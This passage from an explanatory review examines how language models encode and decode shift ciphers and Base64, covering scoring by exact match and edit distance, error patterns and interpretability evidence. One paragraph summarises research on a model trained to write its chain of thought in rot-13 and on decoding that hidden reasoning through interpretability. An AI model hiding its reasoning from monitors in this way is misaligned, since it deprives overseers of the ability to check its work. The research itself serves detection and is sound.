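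At shifts of 6 and 9, GPT-4o got more English texts than random-word texts exactly right, but it also made more character errors on the English. This is probably because a model that fails on an English text writes some other English text, which differs from the correct one in most of its letters. With random words there is no obvious alternative, so a failed answer stays closer to the original. This explanation also fits GPT-4o's character error rate on English texts at shifts of 6, 9 and 12, which was 55% when it decoded, so that the right answer was readable English, and 30% when it encoded.

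A model's score for Base64 encoding depends on which strings the evaluator compares. *Base64Bench* decodes the model's output and compares the result with the original text, giving zero to anything that doesn't decode. For example, the correct encoding of "catcat" is Y2F0Y2F0. A model that writes Y2F0Y2E0 has one wrong character, and its score drops only slightly because the string decodes to "catca4". A model that leaves out the first 2 and writes YF0Y2F0 is also one edit away from the correct Base64, but it scores zero. Base64 is decoded in groups of four characters, so a standard decoder rejects a string of seven. *Base64Bench* acknowledges that models may therefore be slightly better at encoding than its similarity scores suggest. Measuring the edit distance between the model's Base64 and the correct Base64 avoids this problem.

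Evaluators need both exact match and edit distance. Exact match is the right test of whether someone could use the output, since a key with one wrong character does not work. Edit distance measures how close the model came to the correct answer. A large difference between the two scores is a good reason to read the model's incorrect answers.

### What the wrong answers reveal

For a shift cipher, the evaluator can find the shift the model applied by subtracting each letter of the answer from the corresponding letter of the ciphertext (mod 26). In rot-20, "cat" becomes "wun". The table shows some possible answers.

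| Answer | Shift applied to each letter | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 20, 20, 20 | Correct decoding |
| qoh | 6, 6, 6 | Counting in the wrong direction |
| jha | 13, 13, 13 | Use of rot-13 instead |
| cau | 20, 20, 19 | Miscounting one letter by one place |
| car | 20, 20, 22 | Guessing the end of the word |

One answer proves little, because a miscount can also produce a real word, but hundreds of answers give a clear distribution. Musawi and Lu checked for direction errors more simply, by also accepting answers shifted in the opposite direction. The exact-match scores did not change, so no model had decoded a whole text in the wrong direction. This check would miss the letter-by-letter confusion that Prabhakar and colleagues found in GPT-4.

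Accuracy by letter position is another clue, because context helps and misleads more as an answer goes on. Under the free prompt, GPT-4o got the first letter right 84% to 98% of the time on English texts, depending on the shift, and 92% to 98% on random words. By the third letter, its accuracy was 76% to 100% on English and 64% to 76% on random words. GPT-4o was therefore about as good at converting the first letter in both kinds of text, and the difference appeared later. Musawi and Lu attribute the decline to the model's tendency to produce likely text. The model may also have skipped a letter, which would put every later letter in the wrong position. Edit distance counts a skipped letter as one error, so comparing it with accuracy by position would show how often this happened.

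A model can shift every letter correctly and still put the letters in the wrong order. In February 2025, Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek-R1 five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "udnler coptzh". Four of the five answers had the right letters with two neighbours swapped, as in "udnelr coptzh". The fifth had an s instead of a t, which is one place short. Exact-match scoring would give R1 zero, which would suggest that it couldn't do the task at all.

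Reasoning models may also reject a correct answer because it looks wrong. When the plaintexts were random words, QwQ-32B, from the makers of Qwen, kept treating its decoded text as a possible error because it wasn't English, and often ran out of tokens before answering. R1 did something similar on a random-word item but answered correctly. Stating in the prompt that the plaintext may be meaningless should reduce this problem.

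Errors on long strings can show whether a model becomes less accurate per letter as strings get longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* fits accuracy on strings of N letters with curves that include e^(−aN − bN²). The error rate per letter is constant if b is zero and rises with N if b is positive. A rising rate suggests that the model has trouble keeping its place in the string rather than trouble with the rule.

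### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. *PatchLens* (2026) distinguishes observational methods, which read activations to show what the model represents, from interventional methods, which change activations to show what the model uses.

Some of the earliest findings about Base64 came from Anthropic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. Single neurons responded to many unrelated kinds of text, so the researchers trained a second network to break the activations into features, patterns that each respond to something more specific. When they allowed 512 features, one responded to Base64. When they allowed 4,096, there were three:

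- One responded mainly to letters in Base64 strings.
- Another responded to single digits and predicted that the next token would not be a digit. This is a side effect of tokenization, because two digits in a row would have formed one token.
- The third responded to Base64 that encodes readable text. The clue was its strong response to ICAgICAg, the encoding of six spaces.

So even a tiny model can tell encoded text from other Base64 without decoding it, by recognizing fragments that are common in encoded text, such as the code for a run of spaces. The model also used such features to generate text. When Bricken and colleagues held one at a high value, the model produced text of the matching kind. But encoding a given message takes more than producing plausible Base64, and the study found no Base64 arithmetic. Two years later, *Base64Bench* still listed how models handle Base64 internally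 as an open project.

More recent work on larger models uses the logit lens, the method that gave weak evidence of code learning in ICL CIPHERS. *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, by Gross, Kaya and colleagues, tested three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on 15 common words and ten ciphers. The models had to encode either a given word or one they identified from its definition. The researchers then applied the logit lens to prompts the models had answered correctly.

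In most cases, the English word appeared in earlier layers and the encoded letters only in the last ones. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote "water" as "w4t3r", the English word was readable around layers 22 to 24 of 32. It split into pieces at layer 28, and the substituted characters appeared in the last two layers. Qwen 3 8B followed a similar order. Because the change happens so late, few layers remain for counting through the alphabet step by step, and a stored table of substitutions is a better explanation.

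With Base64, by contrast, the English word never appeared in Gemma 2 9B, and the first two encoded characters emerged directly. Gemma got 16 of 30 Base64 items right but none in rot-13, Morse or several other ciphers. It may have memorized the Base64 forms of common words, though the logit lens can't confirm this.

When the models decoded a word, the logit lens showed the whole English word as one token. Gross and colleagues conclude that the models did not translate letter by letter, but the evidence is not enough to establish this. The logit lens translates every activation into the model's vocabulary, and each test word was a single token. A model could have worked out the letters in some other internal form, and the lens would still have shown only the finished word.

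*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) found the same order in a larger model fine-tuned to write its chain of thought in rot-13. As the model wrote each enciphered word, the logit lens showed the English word in the model's intermediate and late layers, most clearly around layer 58. The model apparently formed an English word and then enciphered it. Fang and Marks caution that their training method may have encouraged this order. They trained the model on rot-13 versions of its own English reasoning and adjusted its weights only slightly, so it could keep its English processing and add a conversion at the end. The finding also doesn't show whether the conversion used letter swaps or memorized pieces of words.

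Another common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the model's activations. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe may learn the task itself, and that the model's remaining layers may be unable to use the information the probe extracts. The first problem is especially severe with shift ciphers. In rot-13, every f stands for s, so a probe that identifies the current letter as f can output s even if the model has decoded nothing. Such a probe would be as accurate on plaintext letters as on ciphertext letters. A probe for something that doesn't follow from a single letter, such as whether the hidden word is an animal, would be more informative.

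Interventions avoid this problem. Gross and colleagues calculated the average difference between Llama's activations on rot-13 text and on English, then added it to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions. Llama 3.1 8B often replied in languages such as Swahili, Welsh and Somali. They take this as a sign that the model represents ciphers somewhat like languages that are rare in its training data. A simpler possible explanation is that the added difference mostly represented "not English". Llama 3.1 8B got none of the 30 rot-13 items right, so it may have had no working rot-13 procedure for the intervention to trigger.

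Gross and colleagues repeated the experiment with rot-7 and rot-21. On the cipher and definition prompts, the smaller Llama 3.2 3B responded mostly in rot-13, with some English. They conclude that the model falls back on familiar shifts, which agrees with the behavioural evidence that models learn popular shifts separately. However, GPT-4o labelled the outputs, and it may recognize rot-13 more readily than rot-7. A program that tried all 25 shifts on each output would remove that doubt.

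A more direct experiment would copy activations between two prompts that differ only in the shift. Suppose a model is decoding text with a stated shift of 5, and the researcher replaces the activations that represent the 5 with those that represent the 8 in the other prompt. A model with one general procedure should move each letter back eight places, and the same replacement should work for any pair of shifts. If it works only when the new shift is 1, 3 or 13, the model has separate procedures for the popular shifts.
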